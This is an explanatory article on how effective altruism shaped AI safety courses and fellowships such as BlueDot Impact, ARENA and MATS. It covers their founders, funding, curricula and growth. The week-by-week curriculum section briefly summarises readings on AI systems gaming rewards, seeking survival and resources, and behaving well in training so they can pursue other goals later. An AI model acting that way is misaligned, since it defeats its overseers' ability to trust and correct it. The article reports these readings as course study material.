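# Effective altruist origins of AI safety training and fellowship programs

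## What the programs are and what an effective altruist origin means

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and research fellowships that prepare people to work on preventing harm from advanced AI systems. Most operate outside universities, charge nothing and award no degree. Several of the best known began between 2020 and 2022 with founders and money from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. It is harder to say whether the programs still belong to that movement, partly because people can mean different things by "belong".

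### From a first course to a job

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, gives the usual order of steps for someone, such as a software engineer, who wants to become a technical AI safety researcher: a short course, a bootcamp, one or more research fellowships, then a full-time job. It estimates that the whole career change takes a year or more in the median case.

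A course is part-time reading and discussion. People usually start with one from BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. Topics include how researchers study a model's internal workings (interpretability) and test it for dangerous behavior (evaluations). BlueDot staff also use the course to recruit, identifying promising participants and introducing them to hiring managers and fellowship leads. BlueDot calls its courses the "main entry point" to the field, which is believable because BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports more than 10,000 people trained.

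A bootcamp teaches technical skills full-time for several weeks. The standard example is ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), the successor to a bootcamp at the nonprofit Redwood Research. ARENA planned to take about 30 people for its ninth run, in London from October 5 to November 6, 2026. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spend a week on transformers (the design behind today's language models) and interpretability, a week on reinforcement learning, a week on evaluations and a last week on their own project. They write code in pairs for much of this time. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Anyone can also work through the material online, and many fellowship mentors assume applicants know it, according to the *Roadmap*.

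Fellowships pay people to spend months doing research under a mentor. The largest is MATS, which grew out of an existential-risk initiative at Stanford University. Its fellows, whom MATS used to call scholars, work for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can then apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding. A cohort is the group of people who take one run of a program together. Each MATS fellow also joins a stream, which consists of a mentor or research team and the fellows they select and supervise. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

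The *Roadmap* puts the acceptance rate for MATS in summer 2026 at about 5%, so it advises most people to start with part-time, unpaid, online research programs such as SPAR, where someone who applied to several projects in fall 2025 had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting in. It tells machine learning researchers who already have several publications to skip these programs and apply directly to MATS or to employers. The path is therefore common, but many people join it partway or don't take it at all.

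MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and says 75% of alumni now work in the field. They have joined AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and small research nonprofits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, podcast host Nathan Labenz calls MATS the world's largest talent pipeline for AI safety research. He also discloses that he has donated to MATS and that it sponsors his show.

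People in AI safety use the term "field-building" for work meant to bring more people into a research field through courses, fellowships, career advice, shared offices and grants.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

The movement took the name "effective altruism" in 2011, though the groups behind it are a few years older. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective altruism in depth* describes effective altruism as both a research field that tries to find the world's most pressing problems and a practical movement that acts on the findings. Members commonly assess problems by their scale, tractability (how much extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). Some members buy malaria nets, some campaign against factory farming, and others work on pandemics or AI.

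AI entered effective altruism mainly through the idea of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, said in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) that even effective altruists often overlook the second part of this definition because the term suggests extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count, even if nobody died.

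The case for prioritizing such risks starts with how much is at stake. Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that many theories of value imply that even a relatively small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. For example, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting future generations raises the figure further, depending on how many people would live if humanity survived. Many of the movement's leading thinkers accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

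Another reason to prioritize AI safety was that it was neglected. Even now, the Centre for Effective Altruism counts only a few thousand researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values, compared with hundreds of thousands or more working to make the systems more powerful. The gap was presumably wider in the 2010s.

Tractability was the weak part of the case, since nobody knew how to do useful research on systems that did not exist yet. Several developments before 2020 made such research look less hopeless. The 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also by Bostrom, brought the argument to a wide audience. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others founded a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, and some AI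 companies set up alignment teams.

That is the argument members would give, but there is also a simpler historical reason. Researchers who worried about AI were part of the movement from the start. They were among the groups that merged to form it, alongside charity evaluators and people who had pledged part of their income to good causes.

The argument is weaker for members who give little weight to people who do not exist yet, or who doubt that early work can shift the odds by even one in a million. They have reason to keep supporting malaria nets.

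Concern about AI does not require effective altruism. Someone who thinks AI might kill a large number of people in the next ten years can want to prevent it without a theory of future generations, and without comparing it to other causes such as malaria. So a fellow who worries about AI risk may or may not be an effective altruist.

Many members first meet these ideas in student groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports hundreds of student and city groups and runs conferences and an online forum. A typical university group offers an introductory course in which a small cohort does weekly readings and discusses them with a slightly more experienced student. Many groups call this course a fellowship, although it involves neither pay nor research. Students who stay interested may go on to retreats, conferences and career advice, and some start a group or a course themselves. BlueDot's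 courses have much the same format as these introductory courses.

### The rationalists are a separate community

The rationalist community shares many members with effective altruism, especially around San Francisco, so outsiders often treat the two as one. It formed around blogs, above all the forum LessWrong, and its members try to reason more accurately and correct for their own biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to shape LessWrong, also co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying the dangers of advanced AI before effective altruism had a name.

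A person can spend years on LessWrong and come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, yet have no interest in comparing charities. An applicant who tells a program they heard of it through LessWrong could therefore be a rationalist, an effective altruist, both, or a machine learning student who followed a link. Counting every such answer as effective altruist would overstate the movement's reach, but excluding them all would understate it, since the same people often read and write on both communities' forums.

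### Four tests of origin

One can ask who founded a program, who pays for it, how people hear about it, and what it teaches and selects for.

A program's founders are its easiest link to effective altruism to check. If the organizers of an effective altruist student group start a course, the course has an effective altruist origin in the most literal sense. But by this measure its origin would still be effective altruist even if every participant and staff member in 2026 came from outside the movement.

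A program's funders can change, and funding needs careful interpretation as evidence of its origins. The most frequent funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes it as a foundation "inspired by effective altruism". The Centre also notes that in 2016 the foundation became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and few people would call that center's scientists effective altruists on those grounds. A grant is good evidence of what the funder wanted to exist, but much weaker evidence of what the participants believe. Grants can also be hard to trace, because a young project with no legal entity often relies on a fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that receives and manages its money, and the grant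 may appear under the sponsor's name.

How people hear of a program is closer to what most people mean by a pipeline. Programs usually record this as a referral source, which is the applicant's own answer to how they heard about the program. A single answer can leave out several steps. One commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes working for a grantmaker outside the movement and seeing a Coefficient Giving job advertisement on LinkedIn. The commenter then wrote to a college classmate who worked there, and the classmate sent links to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit from within the movement. The commenter eventually took a BlueDot course, and could truthfully have answered "LinkedIn", "a friend" or "80,000 Hours" on an application form.

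What a program teaches and selects for is the hardest test to apply, because it is easy to confuse selecting for skill, for concern about AI, and for commitment to effective altruism as such. Besides Python and some mathematics, ARENA looks for applicants who "genuinely care about AI safety", a requirement that goes beyond skill but that plenty of people outside the movement would meet. Much of ARENA's syllabus would fit into an ordinary university course on machine learning. A program would look effective altruist on this test if it taught people to compare causes and favored applicants who already did so. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* suggests teaching of this kind, with research programs setting aside time for explicit discussion of which problems deserve priority, though its author is quite uncertain whether this would help.

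### One student, four answers

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Ana is in the fourth year of a physics PhD. As far as she knows, she has never met an effective altruist. A labmate sends her a link to a research fellowship that two organizers of an effective altruist student group started in 2021. She has no background in machine learning, but that need not disqualify her. MATS, for example, says it welcomes technical researchers without such experience if they reason well and show research potential. The fellowship admits her based on her physics papers and a coding test. She spends three months on interpretability, and a Coefficient Giving grant pays her stipend.

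Ana's fellowship is effective altruist in its founders and funding, but not in how she heard of it. Its teaching and selection don't look effective altruist either, though this is less clear, because somebody had to decide that interpretability was worth three months of a physicist's time.

A few more facts could change the answer. The labmate may have learned of the fellowship from a university effective altruism group. The movement would then have reached Ana indirectly, but she wouldn't know it and the application form wouldn't record it. Or Ana may arrive with no view on existential risk and leave with a firm one after three months of lunches with people who mostly talk about it. The program would then recruit from outside the movement but still produce people who share much of the movement's thinking.

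### Two readings

On one reading, the programs remain an effective altruist pipeline, however they are now named or described. The founders came from the movement, its funders still pay for the programs, and newcomers pass through its groups, forums or advisers at some point. On another reading, effective altruists supplied the first organizers and grants, but the programs now draw on the wider machine learning world. Participants have increasingly come through university departments, AI companies and governments, as Ana did.

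The founding stories fit both readings, so they can't decide between them. Funding is also limited evidence, because the second reading could be right about where the people come from even if Coefficient Giving pays for nearly everything. The answer therefore depends mostly on recruiting and selection, and on who started and funded the newer programs.

The years since 2023 matter most because of two events in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's major funders, collapsed, which gave programs a reason to distance themselves from the movement. OpenAI also released ChatGPT, which gave programs a far larger public that was already thinking about AI. A program that later dropped an effective altruist name might have been hiding a connection that still held or describing a change that had already happened, and the new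 name alone is not enough to tell which.

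## 2020 to 2022: a Cambridge student group's reading course becomes BlueDot Impact

In 2020, the only regular event for people in Cambridge, England, who wanted to learn about AI safety was a group discussion of a paper or blog post. Newcomers couldn't follow the conversation and often didn't come back, while the regulars had to keep explaining the same ideas.

Studying alone was not much easier. The usual advice was to talk to a researcher or read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research that shares many of its posts with LessWrong. But the forum had no reading order, and beginners couldn't tell its important posts from the half-finished ones. Researchers had little time for basic questions, and less confident people didn't like to ask.

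In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, of the student group Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge), talked this over with Richard Ngo, a PhD student at the university. The podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces Ngo as a former research engineer at DeepMind who had since joined OpenAI to work on governance and forecasting. Ngo offered to compile a structured reading list so that newcomers could learn the basics before joining the discussion group. The list became the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

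### From ten group leaders to 168 participants

Erwan and Ngo tested the course on ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. From January to March 2021, Ngo and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. The ten gave feedback and learned to lead discussion groups themselves.

Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and in late May the organizers opened applications to anyone. Erwan expected about 50 and got more than 250, perhaps partly because lockdown kept many people at home. He accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK.

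The organizers ranked participants by AI safety knowledge, machine learning skills and career stage, then put people of similar rank in groups of about five. Each week participants read for around two hours and joined a 90-minute video call with a facilitator. After seven weeks they could spend about ten hours on a project of their own.

Ngo took this format from the introductory courses that effective altruist groups were already running at universities. He relied mostly on existing texts because he had no time to write new ones. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to write its own AI safety teaching materials and failed. RAISE's organizer later looked at the Cambridge course, concluded that using existing readings made a course far easier to produce, and was puzzled not to have thought of it.

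Effective altruists founded the summer course, and the organizers advertised it on AI safety mailing lists and through the mailing list and Slack workspace for effective altruist groups. Applicants didn't have to be effective altruists, but given that advertising, many probably were. Facilitators in the following round could donate their stipend directly to EA Cambridge or to EA Funds, a grantmaker within the movement. Erwan afterwards listed as one of the course's benefits that more people in the effective altruism community now had a broad understanding of AI risk.

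On average, participants estimated their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. This is weak evidence that the course changed minds, because only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the feedback form, and they gave both estimates at the end, relying on memory for the first. The 57.5% figure is more informative, since it suggests that many people already leaned towards the field when they arrived. About half reported no change in how worried they were about AI, while 42% were more worried and 5% less.

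Erwan thought many participants might do more good by working on other problems. For the next round, he wanted to encourage participants to compare AI with other causes themselves rather than defer to the consensus among effective altruists. That would have brought the teaching closer to effective altruism, even for participants who then decided against working on AI.

Some AI safety researchers doubted that the course was a good idea. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and they expected other serious people to do the same. The organizers replied that even very able people waste months building their own curriculum and may never find the most important work. The number of applications supports the organizers, since it suggests that many interested people had not managed to teach themselves.

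Others worried that the course would spread the idea of AGI and inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organizers relied partly on applicants' stated interest in safety. They also argued that after ChatGPT came out, a course added little to the attention AGI was already getting. That is a fair defense of running the course in 2023, but not of the decision to run it in 2021.

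### The curriculum, week by week

Ngo kept changing the readings between rounds. The version he posted in October 2021, for the round starting in January 2022, had an optional introduction to machine learning, then seven weeks of core readings, then a project.

Week 1 covered what AGI is and when it might arrive. Participants read Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and part of Ngo's own essay series, *AGI safety from first principles*. They also read "The Bitter Lesson", in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods that depend on human design. If so, people might build AGIs whose thinking they barely understand. In the last reading, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarized a forecast that computers would probably be able to train neural networks as large as a human brain within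 four decades, though with great uncertainty.

Week 2 covered how an AGI could end up with goals that people don't want. One problem, outer alignment, is that designers may fail to write a reward (the score a system learns to maximize) that captures what they mean. A DeepMind blog post gave examples of simple systems that scored well without doing the intended task. Hubinger and his co-authors explained inner alignment, the problem that a system might learn to pursue something else even with the right reward. In a chapter from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give an AGI reasons to seek survival and resources.

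One participant from the first round pointed out that these readings assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed that this was an important question and added part of a report in which Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy argues that people are likely to build such systems.

Week 3 covered how misaligned AGIs might cause a catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this could happen, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that AI progress could speed up dramatically. Hubinger and his co-authors discussed systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. A second piece by Christiano gave an overview of work that might prevent such a catastrophe.

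Week 4 introduced techniques for training AI on human data. A system can copy what people do, learn a reward from their feedback on its behavior, or work out their goals by watching them. The readings included a lecture by Sergey Levine, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, and posts about experiments in which researchers trained systems on human feedback.

Those techniques become unreliable when a task is too complex for a person to judge the result. Week 5 covered ways to break such tasks into pieces that people can check. In one OpenAI paper, for example, a model summarized short passages of a book and then summarized the summaries. In debate, another proposal, two AI systems argue and a human judges who is right. Participants also read about iterated amplification, in which people do a task with AI help on its pieces and use the results to train a stronger AI.

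In week 6 participants read Chris Olah and colleagues on interpretability, then Soares and others at MIRI on a mathematical theory of how an AI relates to the world it is part of. The week 7 readings on governance included Allan Dafoe on what the field could achieve, Jesse Clifton on failures of cooperation, Muehlhauser on Open Philanthropy's own grants, and Bostrom on the chance that some future invention proves catastrophic. Participants then had about four weeks for a project, which they presented at a final session.

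Roughly 18 of the 28 core readings came from MIRI, Open Philanthropy, effective altruist or existential-risk research groups, or authors writing for the Alignment Forum. The other ten or so were machine learning papers, lectures and posts by researchers at universities and AI companies. Only Sutton's essay and the DeepMind post came from mainstream machine learning in the first three weeks, but nearly all the readings in weeks 4 and 5 did. Participants therefore learned the reasons to worry about AI mostly from effective altruists and rationalists, and the possible solutions mostly from machine learning researchers.

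The two groups overlap, though. Christiano wrote two of the week 3 readings and was lead author on machine learning papers in weeks 4 and 5. None of the core readings was an introduction to effective altruism, so someone could finish the course without encountering the case for comparing charities.

At first, participants who cared more about policy could swap the last three weeks for governance readings. *AI Governance Course* then announced a separate 11-week program with its own readings, discussions and project.

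### Three founders and a course on meat substitutes

Erwan had the most direct link to effective altruism. Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) lists him as a former executive director of EA Cambridge and as biosecurity adviser to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative.

Jamie Bernardi had worked in machine learning and had run the reading group. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalls a physics degree and two years at a Cambridge start-up, where he built software that recognized sounds such as breaking glass. During the pandemic he began working part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. They designed an algorithm that assumes the worst case and asks a human for help when its next action might cause harm. He won a grant to continue full-time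 and left his job, planning to do a PhD. In 2021 he started running the AI safety course alongside his research, and the course soon became his main work.

Will Saunter, who had been at the same college, worked on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products). Cambridge Global Food Security's *Cambridge Alternative Protein Network* names him as one of the network's two coordinators. He also wrote the original curriculum for the Alternative Protein Fundamentals Programme, according to EIT Food Alt Protein Project's *Welcome to the Fundamentals Program by the Alt Protein Project*.

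That program, a sister to the AI course, ran for eight weeks from the end of January 2022, with two to three hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each week. Protein Production Technology's *Alternative Protein Fundamentals Programme* describes one track on the science and another on policy and business. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to animal products, helped develop the program.

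Effective altruism is the main link between meat substitutes and misaligned AI, since its members work on both factory farming and AI. After the summer of 2021, the Cambridge organizers were also developing courses on biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. They were applying their method for getting people into neglected fields to one field after another, so AI safety was only part of the original plan.

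The three founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation that Bernardi doesn't name. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, BlueDot Impact said the team behind the AI and protein courses wanted to focus solely on courses. It aimed to get more people working on "some of the world's most pressing problems" and hoped to help those who had useful skills but hesitated to change careers. The founders may have been planning the split for some time, since one of them had started thinking about names in summer 2021.

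The announcement also described improvements that match the problems of the 2021 course. Erwan had run that round without a proper team. His scheduling tool failed for participants in India, showing them one hour a day instead of 24, and he had to enter their availability by hand. Participants had wanted more contact with each other and more help with what to do next. BlueDot now had a permanent team, was working with teaching experts, and was building systems to help participants network and find opportunities after a course.

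Ngo was not a founder, but his curriculum stayed in use. An archived copy credits him with compiling and maintaining it, and directs readers to a new version for the round beginning in February 2023.

### How many people has BlueDot trained?

BlueDot Impact gives four figures in its own timeline, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Year | Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | Participants in one AI safety course |
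| 2023 | 900 | People trained that year in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity |
| 2024 | 3,500 | People trained that year in all subjects, though it may be a running total |
| 2026 | Over 10,000 | Everyone trained so far in all subjects |

The 400 reportedly took BlueDot's "first" AI safety course, but 168 people had already taken the summer 2021 round. It is unclear whether the 400 joined the January 2022 round, before BlueDot existed, or a later one.

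The 2024 figure, 3,500, is the hardest to interpret. If the figures through 2024 are all yearly, they add up to 4,800. This fits Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, the page for a later London event, which gives a total of over 5,000 since 2022. But in March 2025 the organizer of another AI safety group put BlueDot's 2024 participants at about 2,500. Adding the 400 and 900 from earlier years gives 3,800, close enough to 3,500 that BlueDot might have meant a running total. The layout of the timeline makes the yearly reading seem somewhat more likely.

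The figure of over 10,000 is clearly cumulative. Impactpool's *BlueDot Impact* gives an earlier total of over 7,000, which also combines AI safety, governance and biosecurity. None of these totals shows how many people studied technical AI safety, and someone who took two courses may be counted twice.

Some of the growth also came from shorter courses. By early 2025 BlueDot was running a five-day introduction almost every week alongside 12-week courses, and people counted as "trained" could have taken either. But the current technical course takes 30 hours, not much less than the total of about 34 hours that participants reported in 2021, when they spent 4.8 hours a week for seven weeks.

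### What BlueDot does in 2026

The courses, with their readings and small groups, are still the most recognizable part of the original project. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), an index of its blog, includes guides to courses on AGI strategy and frontier AI governance. BlueDot Impact also teaches biosecurity, but it no longer lists alternative proteins as a subject.

Besides running courses, BlueDot finds people, funds them and helps them start new projects. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It has 20 staff, some of whom work as "talent investors", and plans to have 50 within a year.

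Its in-person programs include "incubator weeks" for people starting AI safety companies or nonprofits. BlueDot Impact's *startup studio*, a post written when the team had five people, explains why it runs them. BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and wanted 100,000 by 2030, so it needed founders to create organizations where they could work. Its AGI Strategy course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. BlueDot invited a handful to incubator weeks and made early grants for work on AI insurance and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

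It also tried choosing a problem first and then looking for a founder. The staff spent three weeks studying stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics, interviewing more than 50 experts, before they began approaching experienced entrepreneurs. They feared that in a severe pandemic, workers who supply food, water and power would stay home if they had no good masks, and that lockdowns would then collapse.

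Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a BlueDot incubator week in London with a deadline in May 2026, so people could still find BlueDot through the movement, though one listing can't show how many did.

BlueDot also makes grants, including the kind that had let Bernardi leave his job. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each, for small projects and events. BlueDot has separate grants for journalists and for new organizations. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people changing careers. BlueDot has awarded 84 of these, averaging about $63,000.

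Recipients of career grants must work full-time on their career change and send weekly updates. Applicants don't need a fixed plan or a previous BlueDot course, but they must show recent work and explain how their success could help reduce catastrophic risks from AI or biological threats. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, because it thinks most people have more direct ways into the field.

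In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications to its career-change program jointly with BlueDot. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision on which applicants to fund.

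## 2021 to 2023: MATS grows out of a Stanford existential-risk initiative

Someone who finished the Cambridge reading course in 2021 knew the basics of alignment and had perhaps spent ten hours on a project. That was rarely enough for a research job, and experienced researchers had little time to train beginners. MATS began as an attempt to help people move from reading groups into research. Its first organizers worked for a Stanford initiative that professors and effective altruist students had launched in 2020 to study several ways civilization could end.

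### A course on preventing human extinction

Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies infectious diseases, wanted to teach undergraduates about preventing human extinction. He emailed Paul Edwards, a new Stanford hire he had never met. Edwards had worked on climate change for 30 years, and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war. He agreed at once, and they first taught the course in spring 2019, covering nuclear war, climate change, plague and uncontrollable AI. About 100 students took it in its second year, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

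Effective altruists became involved after that. Luby recalled that someone from the movement had contacted him, "maybe Kuhan". This was Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy also contacted Luby. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) launched on May 15, 2020, led by Luby and Edwards. It was a joint effort by Edwards's program in science, technology and society, the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation, its global health program and the local effective altruism community. Jeyapragasan helped design SERI and led some of the work on its summer program, which offered undergraduates $7,500 each to do a project with a mentor.

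The student movement was therefore one of several founding partners, and the professors had started their course before any effective altruist wrote to them. AI did not dominate the applications for the first summer either. Students mostly proposed projects on climate change, with others on nuclear policy and bioengineering.

Over the next year SERI moved closer to the effective altruism movement. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes SERI's summer fellowships with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and its reading groups on AI safety, biosecurity and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Participants in SERI's April 2021 conference included Stuart Russell and a former deputy secretary general of NATO. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended SERI partly because it might create a "talent pipeline" into work on existential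 risk. Open Philanthropy gave SERI $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support.

### The trial with one mentor

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop had organized hackathons and summer research programs for SERI. In autumn 2021 they started a trial of ML Alignment Theory Scholars, the original meaning of MATS. They wanted more people to work on alignment theory, by which they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, who had led half of the first Cambridge pilot and whose work was on the Cambridge syllabus.

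Zhang and Warlop asked the Cambridge course's facilitators which participants were promising, then interviewed those people instead of holding an open application. The scholars they chose worked ten paid hours a week for six weeks, starting with Hubinger's reading list. Each then picked a piece of research from Hubinger's selection, usually an Alignment Forum post, and wrote a post that explained it more clearly and developed it further. In *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021), Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop said they would publish 10 to 15 of these posts in December and asked readers for feedback. Hubinger would then decide which scholars could go on to original research.

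Starting with rewrites of other people's posts suited a research program with a single busy mentor, because Hubinger could check whether someone had understood a familiar argument much faster than he could supervise new work.

Five people went on to do about two months of research, including Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that all five had come from the first EA Cambridge course. So an effective altruist student group had trained the entire first cohort, its facilitators had recommended them, and Open Philanthropy paid for the program. No later cohort fits the idea of an effective altruist pipeline as closely, though this one had only five people.

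### The 2022 program, step by step

During the pilot, Kidd went to Berkeley, met the organizers and told them how he would have run it. They invited him to help with the next one. In April 2022 they opened applications to anyone, so applicants no longer had to come through the Cambridge course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, still described the ideal applicant as someone with technical research experience, strong motivation to work on alignment, and as much knowledge of the field as a graduate of that course.

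The summer program had five steps:

1. Applicants chose one or more of six mentors and answered questions that each mentor had written.
2. From June 6 to July 1, those who got in spent about ten hours a week on online readings and group discussions about one research agenda.
3. From July 4 to 15, each scholar tried working with a mentor in a two-week "research sprint". Scholars received $6,000 for completing the training and the sprint.
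4. If the sprint went well, the scholar spent eight weeks doing research in Berkeley, from July 25 to September 16. The program covered housing and office space and paid another $16,000 at the end.
5. Mentors could then extend the funding of promising scholars.

The organizers said they wanted to support many approaches to alignment because nobody knew which would work. They thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of the field because they lacked contacts, peers, money or willingness to take risks.

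One reader of the announcement objected that an undergraduate whose sprint went badly would lose most of a summer, so cautious students might not apply. The reader suggested several shorter sprints with different mentors, like the lab rotations in some PhD programs. The objection is a good one, because the organizers had said they wanted to remove barriers that included low tolerance for risk. They partly fixed the problem later. By summer 2023, scholars moved from training to research by default, and 60 of 69 did so.

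The winter cohort had six weeks of online training, two months in Berkeley from January 2023, and a possible two-month extension in Berkeley or London. In *SERI MATS Program*, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) expected scholars to meet their mentor for one to two hours a week and attend seminars or workshops two or three times a week. Afterwards scholars would look for jobs at alignment organizations, continue in academia, or apply for grants as independent researchers. The organizers suggested two grantmakers, one of them the FTX Future Fund, about a month before FTX collapsed. Kidd says MATS never took FTX money and thinks it is one of the few projects from that summer's funding boom to have survived.

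Because mentors had so little time for scholars, MATS hired coaches to advise them on planning, productivity and careers. It kept the coaches separate from anyone who evaluated scholars, since a scholar might hide a problem from the mentor who would decide whether they could stay.

By summer 2023, the extension had its own competitive application process. Halfway through the research phase, scholars had to submit a plan describing a danger from AI, how their research could reduce it, and a specific project. A staff member and seven former scholars graded the plans. The program's leaders then considered the grades, the mentor's endorsement, and any outside funding the scholar had won. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that the program accepted 25 of 33 applicants.

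### Leaving Stanford

SERI could not pay the scholars, so it relied heavily on partners. Open Philanthropy funded the first cohort through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that also helped with the finances. BERI supported the second cohort too, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. For the third, Open Philanthropy gave the money to AI Safety Support instead. Conjecture, an AI safety company, used an Open Philanthropy grant to provide office space and operations staff for a London extension. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, also supported the winter 2022–23 program.

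The announcements from 2021 to 2023 do not list Luby or Edwards as organizers or mentors, and the scholars did their research in Berkeley. Stanford seems to have contributed mainly the initiative's name and the two organizers who had gained their experience there.

In their call for summer 2023 applications, the organizers still described MATS as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI. Rocket and colleagues call it "formerly SERI MATS" in their retrospective on that cohort. The program therefore separated from Stanford around the middle of 2023. BERI remained its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when MATS became an independent charity, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*.

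SERI continued without MATS. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* no longer lists AI by name among its concerns, which are nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism, other dangers from biotechnology, catastrophic accidents or misuse, and extreme climate change and environmental damage.

### The people who run it

Both original organizers soon left. Zhang co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Warlop helped run one more program before leaving. Christian Smith joined in June 2022, and he and Kidd have led MATS since. Kidd is now chief executive and Smith is chief operating officer, and MATS lists both as co-founders.

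Kidd helped organize the effective altruist group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, while working on a physics PhD that he completed in 2022. He had also held leadership roles in the Scouts, but had never managed people in a job. Smith studied particle physics and teaching at Stanford and did research at CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to The Org's *Christian Smith*, a business directory entry, he also coordinated events and movement-building projects for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

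Neither man's profile on the MATS website mentions this work for the movement, so staff profiles probably understate such connections. The site lists about 70 staff in 2026, of whom only six mention effective altruism and eight mention having taken or taught a BlueDot course. The rest include a former US diplomat, a physician who did cardiology research at Johns Hopkins, and a structural engineer who turned to AI safety after hearing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton speak in 2024.

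The people who select fellows have closer ties to the movement. Juan Gil, who leads the team that chooses fellows and mentors, used to be a professional organizer for Boston's effective altruism and AI safety communities. The person in charge of finding and selecting fellows previously built selection systems for effective altruist and AI safety organizations. MATS lists four outside board members: Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research; the chair of BlueDot's board; the AI program director of Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work; and a former diplomat.

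### From one mentor to about 100

| Cohort | Mentors | Scholars or fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, early 2022 | 1 | 5 |
| Summer 2022 | 6 at the time of the announcement | About 30 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 at the time of the announcement | Funding for about 60, as Kidd recalls |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 60 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 |

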